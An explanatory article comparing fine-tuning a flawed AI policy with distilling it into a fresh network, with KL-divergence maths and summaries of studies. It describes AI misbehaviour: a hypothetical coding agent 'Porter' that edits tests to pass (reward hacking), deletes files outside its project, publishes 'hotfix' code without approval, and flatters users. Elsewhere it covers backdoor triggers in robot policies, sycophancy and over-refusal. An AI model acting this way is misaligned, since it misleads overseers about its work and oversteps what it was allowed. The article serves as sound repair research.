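# Fine-Tuning a Flawed Policy or Distilling It into a Fresh Network

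## The choice after a flaw is found

Fine-tuning and distillation are two ways of correcting an AI agent that has already learned to do something its developers do not want. Fine-tuning continues training the same neural network. Distillation trains a second network on the first one's behaviour, ideally only the good part, and then replaces the first with the second. Developers can also keep the old agent for a while as a guide during a new round of trial-and-error learning, or discard it and start again.

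Engineers first met the problem in game-playing and robotics, mostly because they wanted to change an agent's design without losing months of training, not because the agent misbehaved. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, recount that OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 trained for ten months while its code and game environment kept changing. To avoid starting over, its developers enlarged the trained network by a kind of surgery on the weights. With language models, distillation has become routine. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a now popular last stage of training in which one student network learns from several specialist teachers, with nine for the model Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4.

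### Policies, weights and rewards

An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Lambert's thermostat example, the situation is the room's temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and one possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text, or in some accounts the whole reply. A neural network stores the policy in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights, and developers cannot simply read the policy off them. They mostly learn what an agent does, and find its flaws, by running it.

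A *reward* is a score for what the agent has just done. The thermostat might earn one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the expected *return*, the total of present and future rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward three steps away counts about 73% as much as an immediate one. In language-model training, developers often give one reward for the whole reply and do not discount. The reward, such as the result of an automatic test or a second model's estimate of what people would prefer, is usually a stand-in for what the developers want.

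Training has to start from some set of weights. *Random initialisation* sets them to random numbers, which gives a policy with no skill. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. Developers save many of them, so a flawed agent often has earlier checkpoints that lack the flaw or have not yet developed it. Developers may also keep *replay data*, a log of situations, actions and rewards from the agent's earlier runs, from which another network can learn. The typical failure of learning from a log alone is that the new policy proposes actions the log never covered, according to *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on decision support for the bluffing game Coup.

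Several of the methods also need a number for how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies P and Q in the same situation, it adds up over the possible actions a:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose the old thermostat policy P switches the heater on in a cold room with probability 0.9, while an untrained policy Q does so with probability 0.5. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies were identical. Swapping P and Q changes the result to KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.51, because the average now uses Q's probabilities. When P is a teacher and Q its student, the first is the *forward* KL and the second the *reverse* KL.

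Ordinary fine-tuning also uses KL divergence. Lambert explains that developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This penalty protects skills the model already has, but if the starting point is a flawed agent, it also makes the flaw harder to remove.

### Four courses

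The table sets out what each course takes from the old agent.

| Course | Starting weights | What developers reuse | What they discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | The flawed agent's current weights | The weights, with everything stored in them | Nothing at first; further training overwrites some behaviour |
| Distillation into a fresh network | Random, or an earlier checkpoint | The old agent's outputs, often after filtering | The flawed agent's weights |
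| New reinforcement learning guided by the old agent | Random, or an earlier checkpoint | The old agent's outputs for a time, and sometimes its logged data | The flawed agent's weights, and later its guidance |
| Restart | Random | Nothing | Weights, outputs and logged data |

*Repair in place* usually means more training, on better examples or with a corrected reward, but it can also mean editing the weights directly. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports using a formula to calculate such an edit for a robot policy that misread an instruction and kept dropping a cube outside a bowl. The edit raised successes from 27 to 106 out of 128 starts, fixing 81 failures and breaking 2 starts that had worked before. The paper's title uses "distilling" even though no second network replaces the first, which shows how loosely the field uses the term.

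In *distillation into a fresh network*, the student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every action, which is policy distillation in the strict sense. It may instead imitate a sample of the teacher's actions, which language-model developers often call distillation too. Either way, the student trains only on the situations its developers give it, and its behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises.

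Guided reinforcement learning adds the reward back in, so the student learns from its own successes and failures while an extra loss term pulls it towards the old agent's choices. The best-known forms are kickstarting and reincarnating reinforcement learning. Developers reduce the pull to zero during training, which is called weaning, so that the student can differ from the old agent.

After a *restart*, only what the developers have learned carries over, such as a better reward. Language-model developers can also restart partially by returning to a model that has only been pretrained on text and repeating the later training without the old agent's outputs.

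The table omits rolling back a release because a rollback undoes an update without producing a corrected one. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The rollback took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It ended the immediate problem, but the company still needed another way to get the improvements it had wanted from the update.

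Keeping more of the old agent doesn't always produce a better new one. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of continuing to train policies through live practice after they had been trained on logged data. Starting the live phase from random weights beat standard fine-tuning on aggregate, which the paper attributes to restored plasticity, a network's remaining ability to learn something new. Distilling the old policy into a reinitialised network did better than either. However, the comparison concerns task performance, and the method that performs best can still leave a particular flaw in place.

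### Two senses of "fresh"

A fresh network is one whose weights do not come from the flawed agent. In game-playing and control research, it usually starts from random weights. With language models, it more often starts from an earlier checkpoint, typically the *pretrained base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or agent. Developers seldom want to train the base model again because doing so is expensive.

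*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows for both fine-tuning the flawed policy and distilling it into a fresh network. It focuses mainly on distilling the skills learned through reinforcement learning back into the base model from which that training began. This helps most if the base model is not itself systematically misaligned, which the proposal describes as a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than today's.

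The Chinese company DeepSeek did something close to this in making its reasoning model R1. It had trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek went back to the base model instead of training R1-Zero further. According to the longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team sampled R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of problems and kept the answers that were correct and readable. It then had another model tidy the text and translate stray passages into the language of the question, and trained the base model on the result.

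The team then ran a round of reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. They collected about 600,000 filtered reasoning samples from the resulting model and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that training on this data again started from the base model, not from the checkpoint from the earlier stages. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1, which therefore combines distillation into the base model with ordinary further training.

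R1 still had some language mixing. Guo and colleagues warn that it may reason and reply in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. They suspect this comes from the base checkpoint, which was trained mainly on text in those two languages. An earlier checkpoint is free only of flaws that arose after it. A network with random weights inherits no flaws from earlier training, but it has to learn the skill from scratch.

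### Four kinds of flaw

Which course is suitable depends largely on the flaw. Porter is a hypothetical language-model agent that maintains a company's software. It reads tickets describing faults, edits the code, runs the tests and writes a short report. Its developers trained it from a pretrained base model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests. After some months of use, they know of four flaws in it.

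**Flattery** is the frequent, visible flaw. Nine in ten of Porter's reports open by praising whoever filed the ticket, and anyone who reads a handful will notice. But a visible flaw can still go unmeasured. OpenAI admits that before it released the GPT-4o update, its standard evaluations looked good and a small trial with users went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

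About once in 5,000 tasks, Porter makes a **stray deletion**, which means it deletes files outside the project it is working on. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, there is about an 82% chance that this would never happen. A training set of 100,000 recorded runs would contain about twenty cases. The developers could easily miss the flaw in testing and still pass it on to the student.

The third flaw depends on a trigger. Porter asks for approval before publishing code unless the ticket is labeled "hotfix", when it publishes at once. Unlike a rare flaw, this one will never show up in tests that leave out the label, however many are run. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in real agents, which broke their operating rules after seeing a precedent that was itself correct. Distillation removed most of the effect on new examples.

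Porter **edits tests** because the reward encourages it. Porter earns reward when tests pass, and it has learned that rewriting a failing test is sometimes easier than repairing the code. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal without doing the task it was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case in which the score from a model trained to judge helpfulness kept rising during training while performance on programming-contest problems fell. Porter's other flaws might be accidents of training, but this one will tend to reappear in any network trained on the same reward, including a fresh one.

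Real flaws do not always fit one kind. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, which began with GPT-5.1 and grew over several models. One reward, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The flaw therefore had a trigger and a reward behind it, but it also spread beyond the trigger, since mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt.

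The company then found many creature words in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. It withdrew the reward and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, it settled for adding an instruction.

### What the choice turns on

Suppose Porter's developers train it further until it asks for approval on every hotfix ticket they try. The training may have removed the old behaviour from the weights, or it may have only suppressed it, so that a different prompt or a little more training would bring it back. Which outcome is usual, and can a developer tell which has happened?

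Distillation discards the flawed policy's weights but trains the new network on its outputs. Research on subliminal learning suggests that a student can sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from outputs that show no sign of it. In *Imprinting* (2026), differences between students of different teachers persisted through both filtering and rewriting of the training data. Later preference training made the students more inclined to avoid harm but did not remove the difference between them.

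How well filtering works depends partly on how much of the flaw developers can catch. A program could strip most of the flattery from Porter's reports, but deciding whether a test was edited improperly takes judgement, because programmers sometimes have good reason to change one. Redwood Research raises the possibility that training a capable system tends to produce the same flaw whatever the examples contain, so even a perfectly clean set might not keep it out of the new network. The flaw might also return once the new agent goes back to learning from reward.

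Finally, each option takes computing time and staff time, and puts some of Porter's existing skill at risk. The developers have to decide how much of that skill they would give up to remove an error Porter makes once in 5,000 tasks.

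## The case for repairing the agent in place

Porter handles most tickets well, and it took a long training run to get there. Most of the network is sound, and the developers want to change only a small part of what it does. Further training can target that part and leave the rest alone. A fresh network has to learn the whole job again from the old agent's outputs, and it will get some of it wrong. Porter makes a stray deletion about once in 5,000 tasks. If a student distilled from Porter failed just 1% of the tasks that Porter now completes, the developers would have swapped one deletion for about fifty new failures. That is a serious drawback, though they might accept it because a deleted directory can do more damage than fifty unfixed faults.

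KL divergence measures the size of the correction. If a repair makes stray deletions a hundred times rarer and changes nothing else, the forward KL from the old policy to the repaired one is about 0.0007 over a whole task. Cutting flattery from nine reports in ten to one in ten gives a KL of about 1.76, though all of that change falls in the opening line. These are the smallest changes that would achieve each repair. Real training changes the policy more, and the dispute over repair in place is largely about how much more.

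### Continued training on a corrected reward

To stop Porter from editing tests, the developers could score each run with a protected copy of the tests, so that Porter's edits earn no reward. They would then resume reinforcement learning from the current weights, usually with a lower learning rate so that each training step changes the weights less.

An Atari experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how much a trained network can still gain from fine-tuning. Nature DQN, an agent that learns video games from the screen, had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames of play. The researchers reloaded its weights and replay data, reduced the learning rate and trained it for one million more frames, which raised its combined score over ten games by 50%. Extra training at the old learning rate brought no improvement. They then also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into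 weight changes, and had the agent estimate returns from three steps of play instead of one. With those changes, it needed 20 million frames to match an agent trained from scratch for 400 million, which cut the training time on one graphics processor from a week to a few hours.

This is good evidence about skill and compute but weaker evidence about flaws, because Nature DQN was merely mediocre and the researchers measured only its score. The gains also diminished, since fine-tuning has to keep the old network's design. A simulated humanoid in the same paper got worse with prolonged training. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reusing an agent can pass on its undesirable traits.

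Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried continued training on language models that did have a flaw, and one that came from the reward. Their method first works out what the reward taught. It compares the flawed model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, and trains a second network to give the flawed model's answers the higher score. It then splits that score into many small features, such as verbosity or stock refusals, and marks the ones that run unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. What remains after removing the marked features is the clean reward, R_clean. Training then resumes from the flawed policy π_old with the objective

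maximise E[R_clean] − β · KL(π ‖ π_old)

The second term is the usual KL penalty on the new policy π relative to the flawed one, weighted by β. A stricter version also penalizes the marked features.

In one test, where the researchers knew the true reward, the flawed model's score overstated its quality by 1.86. Training on the clean reward cut this gap to 0.62, and the tougher version cut it to 0.41. In another test, with a model that had become too cautious, the two methods reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 10.8% and 8.2% respectively, while the model still refused about nine in ten harmful ones. General capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

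The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. Porter's developers could collect that many cases of test editing in an afternoon or two, but they would have to run about 500,000 tasks to collect 100 stray deletions.

### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Developers can also skip the reward and show the agent what it should have done. To correct Porter's flattery, they could cut the praise from its old reports and train it on what is left. One method in *IR³* automates something similar. It samples several answers from the flawed model, keeps the one with the best clean score and fine-tunes on that. This achieved about 80% of the improvement with half the computation.

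Much of the evidence for this kind of repair comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. This misalignment is easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed it in a model that had learned from insecure code, whether or not those answers were about code. The paper limits this claim to emergent misalignment.

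Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how closely the corrected examples have to match the flaw. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) to make twelve sets of questions, each with good and harmful answers. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the harmful answers from one set, then on the good answers from each set in turn. They tested the models on 240 other questions spanning 29 subjects. An answer counted as misaligned if a second model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Training on good answers from almost any set brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whichever task had caused the problem, so a developer in this position would not need to know where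 the flaw came from.

The researchers also repaired models by training them with an aligned teacher, and misalignment again fell to near the original level. They suggest that this works so well because the models had received extensive safety training before the harmful fine-tuning. If so, the repair returns a model to a state it had only recently left. Porter may be harder to repair because its flaws arose during a long run of reinforcement learning on a base model, and there may be no well-behaved earlier version to restore.

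Other results are less encouraging, even for flaws that researchers planted themselves. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods, first for making models unsafe and then for making them safe again. Realignment undid only part of the damage and often made the models slightly less useful. In models misaligned with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, realignment occasionally worsened the safety scores. The same happened with Gemma 2 under three of the realignment methods.

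The broadest test so far used AI agents as the repairers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and about three quarters of their methods used text that the flawed model had written itself. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

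closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran audits in which another AI invented scenarios and talked to the model for one, three or five turns. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

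These reductions are real, but much of the flaw remains. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The repairs for all ten failures also reduced the models' ability to follow precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the method for reward hacking lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 10 points. The capability check missed these losses because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. "All learned skill is kept" is therefore too strong a claim for this kind of repair.

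A smaller trial used a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through initial supervised training but little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Using about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the checkpoint's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

Chen and colleagues later narrowed the paper's title to "well-characterized" failures. They point out that an automated researcher has no benchmark to optimize against when a failure is rare or unknown. They also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

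### Flaws with a trigger

Training Porter on corrected tickets won't stop it from publishing hotfixes without approval if none of the tickets carries the label that triggers this behavior. Developers can include the trigger in the training data if they know what it is, but otherwise they will have to look for it first.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) developed such a search, *PolicyCleanse*, for simulated athletes in two-player games. An attacker had trained each "Trojan" agent to play well until its opponent made a certain sequence of movements, and then to fail. PolicyCleanse works in two stages.

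1. It freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it, using the suspect's own reward with the sign reversed. The opponent moves for 10 steps (40 for four-legged agents) and then stays inactive for 50 while the suspect's reward adds up. If the suspect collapses, the opponent's movements count as a pseudo-trigger. They need not match the attacker's exactly.
2. It takes the episodes in which the suspect failed and searches, at each step, for the action that would have earned the most. It then trains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected episodes and normal ones.

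The researchers tested 50 Trojan and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. A single search could easily miss a Trojan, with a success rate as low as 11.6% for the four-legged agents. The researchers classified every agent correctly by repeating the search from different starting conditions. After unlearning, the Trojan agents won at least 3% more often than after an earlier fine-tuning defence. The inventors of that defence had reported that it left some Trojan behaviour in place. The full search took around six hours and the repair about two.

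The search succeeds because the trigger makes the agent lose. Porter's reward doesn't drop when it publishes a hotfix without approval, because the tests still pass, so an opponent searching for drops in reward would not find this flaw. Porter's developers would have to write a separate score for breaking the approval rule, which they could do only if they already suspected that Porter was breaking it.

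When developers can reproduce the trigger, they can use the agent's own good behaviour as the correction. *TMT* (2026), an October 2026 paper on robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, makes two copies of the flawed policy and freezes one as the teacher. It also sets up two simulated scenes that differ only in the trigger. At each step the teacher sees the clean scene and picks a movement, which the simulator carries out in both scenes so that they stay matched. The other copy trains on both views with the loss

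L(ψ) = E[ ‖π_ψ(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π_ψ(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖² ]

Here o is the clean view, õ is the view with the trigger, u is the instruction, π is the frozen teacher and π_ψ is the copy in training. Each term is the squared distance between two sets of movements. The first term preserves the copy's behaviour on clean inputs, and the second trains it to behave the same way when the trigger is present. This is still repair in place, even though it uses a teacher, because the copy starts from the flawed weights.

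The paper's experiments used ten simulated tasks to test the method against three attacks. Success means the robot completed the task in its original instruction.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Success with trigger, before → after | Success without trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch disrupts the task | 0% → 92.2% | 94.0% → 91.8% |
| GoBA | A "toxic box" diverts the robot to the attacker's goal | 0.4% → 94.8% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
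| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot open the gripper | 0% → 95.5% | 94.0% → 94.4% |

The evaluation is preliminary, but the effect is large and normal performance drops by at most 2.2 points. Porter's developers could apply the idea directly by running the old Porter on each ticket without the label and training a copy to behave the same way when the label is present. Porter would still flatter its users as much as before, because the first term of the loss trains the copy to reproduce everything the old policy does on clean inputs.

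All of these results measure behaviour. The 92.2% is the share of test runs with a white patch in which the robot finished its task, and Askin and colleagues' near-zero rate comes from counting bad answers to a fixed set of questions. Other methods, such as relearning tests, are needed to tell whether a flaw has been removed or only suppressed.

### Forgetting

The main objection to repair in place is that it can destroy the skills it is meant to save. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so training it in one situation can change what it does in another. An agent that learns from its own experience gets no practice in situations it doesn't reach, so any damage to its behavior there goes uncorrected.

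Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide an agent's situations into CLOSE ones, which it meets soon after starting, and FAR ones, which it reaches only by getting through the CLOSE ones. In one experiment, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall. The starting policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. While it practised the first two, it forgot how to do the last two. Within 100,000 training steps, its success rate on the final stage had dropped to zero. When it reached that stage again, it had to learn a new solution, and overall it did no better than an agent trained from scratch.

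The paper's experiment with the dungeon game NetHack is closer to Porter's situation, because the starting policy was decent throughout and only needed improving. It had been trained to imitate an expert program and scored over 5,000 points, but it seldom left the first level. Plain fine-tuning made it worse. The equivalent for Porter would be a repair run made up of short tickets that left it writing modest reports but no longer able to manage a week-long database migration.

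The standard reply is a KL penalty for leaving the old policy. Wołczyk and colleagues add to the usual loss a term of the form

E_s[ KL(π_old(s) ‖ π(s)) ]

The effect of penalising departures from the old policy depends on which situations the penalty covers. When the researchers used situations saved from the old policy's training, the robot arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. When they used situations the agent was currently visiting, the NetHack score doubled to more than 10,000, but the robot arm failed completely. The old policy had never learned the arm's first two stages, and the penalty pulled the agent towards the old policy's choices there. A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the old policy. It performed better than plain fine-tuning but worse than the best other method.

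So the penalty should apply only in situations where the old agent is right. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that these can be hard to identify. Porter's developers can easily exempt hotfix tickets, but they would have to judge cases of test editing one by one, and they may not know where to begin with stray deletions.

Wołczyk and colleagues studied only models of up to a billion parameters, and later work on larger ones is more favourable to repair. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples. It used a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, trained to pick up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left unrelated skills almost unchanged, while supervised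 fine-tuning badly eroded them.

The forward KL from the old policy to the new one, measured on the new task alone, was the best predictor of forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting because it trains on the model's own outputs and so mostly shifts probability among things the model already does. But supervised fine-tuning caused even less when the researchers gave the small network examples that solved the task with the least possible KL, so the type of training was not what mattered. Porter's developers should therefore train it on its own reports with the praise removed rather than on example reports written by someone else.

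Other studies support the main point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning across several families and sizes of language model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train robot policies on one task after another with little forgetting, but forgetting increased when the researchers switched to supervised fine-tuning. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained robot policies retain their skills well.

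Forgetting depends on more than the size of the change, though. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation moved a model's outputs almost exactly the same distance, but fine-tuning retained 83% of earlier performance and distillation retained 95%. Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) saved every checkpoint while training language-model agents in five domains and found a persistent gap between the tasks a checkpoint could solve and those that earlier checkpoints had solved. Average scores can hide such losses, so developers who repair an agent in place should retest it on the individual tasks it used to pass.

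Reinforcement learning has been found to change little beyond the behaviour it trains, which preserves flaws as well as skills. Porter would make only about two stray deletions in 10,000 training runs, so even a perfect reward would have almost nothing to correct. The developers could build tasks that make these deletions more likely, but they would first have to find out what triggers them.

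## The case for distilling into a fresh network

If developers distil Porter into its pretrained base model, they do not have to determine whether a repair erased the hotfix behaviour or only suppressed it in the old weights. The risk is instead in what the new network learns from Porter's behaviour.

### How policy distillation works

Policy distillation is supervised learning in which the old agent supplies the answers.

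1. Collect situations by letting the teacher or the student act.
2. Query the teacher for its action probabilities in each situation.
3. Adjust the student's weights to shrink the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's.
4. Repeat until the gap stops shrinking.

The loop needs no reward.

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) distilled trained DQN agents (the teachers) into untrained networks (the students) on Atari games. Each teacher made 5% of its moves at random to vary the games, while the researchers stored every screen with the teacher's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each possible action. After each hour of play, they made 10,000 updates to the student. A student trained on 500 hours of play, less than half as much as its teacher.

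Q-values are not probabilities, so the researchers converted them:

π_T(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how sharply the resulting distribution favours the best action. In Atari games, the best action is often only slightly better than the next. If two actions are worth 1.00 and 1.02, a temperature of 1 gives the better one a probability of 0.505, so the student learns almost nothing about which to prefer. A temperature of 0.01 raises that probability to 0.88. Rusu and colleagues used 0.01 and minimised the forward KL. In Breakout, a student trained this way reached 95% of its teacher's score. A student that learned only the teacher's best action reached 78%, and one that copied the Q-values directly reached 34%.

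Students with a quarter as many weights as their teachers averaged 108% of the teachers' scores over ten games. A single student that learned all ten games averaged 89%, but it scored 155% on Seaquest and only 32% on Space Invaders.

### Who chooses the situations

Write π_T for the teacher's policy, π_θ for the student's and D(s) for the gap between them in situation s. *Teacher-driven* distillation minimises the gap in situations the teacher reaches, and *student-driven* distillation does so in situations the student reaches:

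L_teacher(θ) = E_{s∼π_T}[ D(s) ]

L_student(θ) = E_{s∼π_θ}[ D(s) ]

Either loss can use either direction of KL:

forward: D(s) = Σ_a π_T(a|s) · ln( π_T(a|s) / π_θ(a|s) )

reverse: D(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · ln( π_θ(a|s) / π_T(a|s) )

Suppose the student learns only from tickets that Porter has handled. Early on, it edits the wrong file and ends up in a situation that Porter never gets into. It has no example of how to recover, so it makes more mistakes. In student-driven training, Porter would also score what the student does in that situation.

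In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher in each of 1,000 random grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, then distilled it while the teacher, the student or a random policy chose the moves. Student-driven distillation recovered the teacher's full performance in about a third of the steps that teacher-driven distillation needed, and about a tenth of those needed with random moves. Teacher-driven students matched the teacher better along the teacher's own routes, but a student acting for itself doesn't keep to those routes. The advantage of student-driven distillation shrank when the teacher behaved more randomly. The policy in these worlds was a simple table, so the ratios may not carry over to large networks.

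The same paper tested a flawed teacher, whose preferred action the researchers flipped in a quarter of the situations it visited. Students that copied this teacher in every situation levelled off at 2 to 4 points, while the intact teacher earned about 7. Students that copied it only where its expected return was higher than their own matched the intact teacher's score. That filter would not catch Porter's test editing, because editing tests raises the expected return.

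The direction of KL matters most for actions the student rarely takes. Suppose the teacher chooses equally between two actions, and the student gives one a probability of 0.0001. The forward KL is about 3.9 and would grow without limit as that probability approached zero. The reverse KL is about 0.69 and could barely rise further, because it weights each action by the student's own probability. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, while reverse KL lets it reproduce only part of the teacher's behaviour. The choice of direction also affects which of the teacher's errors the student copies.

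### On-policy distillation of language models

Language-model developers call the student-driven form on-policy distillation. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had small models write summaries, translations and solutions to arithmetic problems, then trained them to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one). These students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained with the usual distillation methods. The approach requires a student that already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful, so language-model developers have to use an earlier checkpoint as the fresh network or first train the network on the teacher's text.

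A simple version appears in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company in October 2025. The student writes a reply, the teacher reads it, and each token y_t earns the reward

r_t = ln π_T(y_t | text so far) − ln π_θ(y_t | text so far)

The average of this reward is the negative reverse KL, so raising the reward lowers the divergence. Every token gets a score, not just the whole reply. In one experiment, the company trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the base model. The student reached its teacher's level in under 10 training steps, while the reinforcement learning had taken 70.

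By 2026, several developers were using the method for the multi-teacher stage that Lambert describes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls it the primary technique for merging expert skills into the final model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student that starts from a general fine-tuned checkpoint and learns from seven specialists, with task rewards switched off. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) allows a mixture of teacher scores and task rewards. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes twelve specialists, rejects training on teacher-written text because the student gets no guidance in the situations its own errors lead to, which is the problem Porter's student ran into. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

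These companies want to merge skills rather than remove flaws, but their practice shows that developers can transfer what one network learned through reinforcement learning to another at production scale.

### When on-policy distillation works

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions for success: the teacher and student must already favour similar next tokens, and the teacher must have learned something that the student's training did not include. A larger model trained by the same recipe often doesn't meet the second condition.

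The researchers took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier checkpoint as the teacher. The student lost almost all of that improvement. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family reduced it to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student did at the start. Porter's developers therefore could not count on a clean early checkpoint to teach Porter good behaviour without eroding its skills.

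Distilling Porter into its own base model should meet both conditions, because Porter was trained from that model and has since learned a great deal. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar pairing in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning and a student that started from the checkpoint before that training. The student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

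However, the student did not learn to solve any new problems. With many attempts at each problem and answers checked by hand, the starting checkpoint had solved 73 problems at least once. The distilled student solved 65 of those 73 and no others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, also found that an untrained base model caught up with distilled ones when given enough attempts. On this evidence, distillation mostly makes good answers more frequent.

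Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, are more optimistic about skills. Their "facts" were random lookup tables, which a model can only memorise, and the skill they tested was combining known facts in unfamiliar structures. Students of a teacher with the extra skill solved 79% of problems with structures that neither model had trained on, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of a teacher with extra facts recalled only 13% of them. Switching to forward KL transferred much of the missing knowledge, which would make sense if the student almost never wrote the right answer by chance. If Porter learned the quirks of a particular codebase during its long training run, its developers should not rely on reverse KL alone to pass them on.

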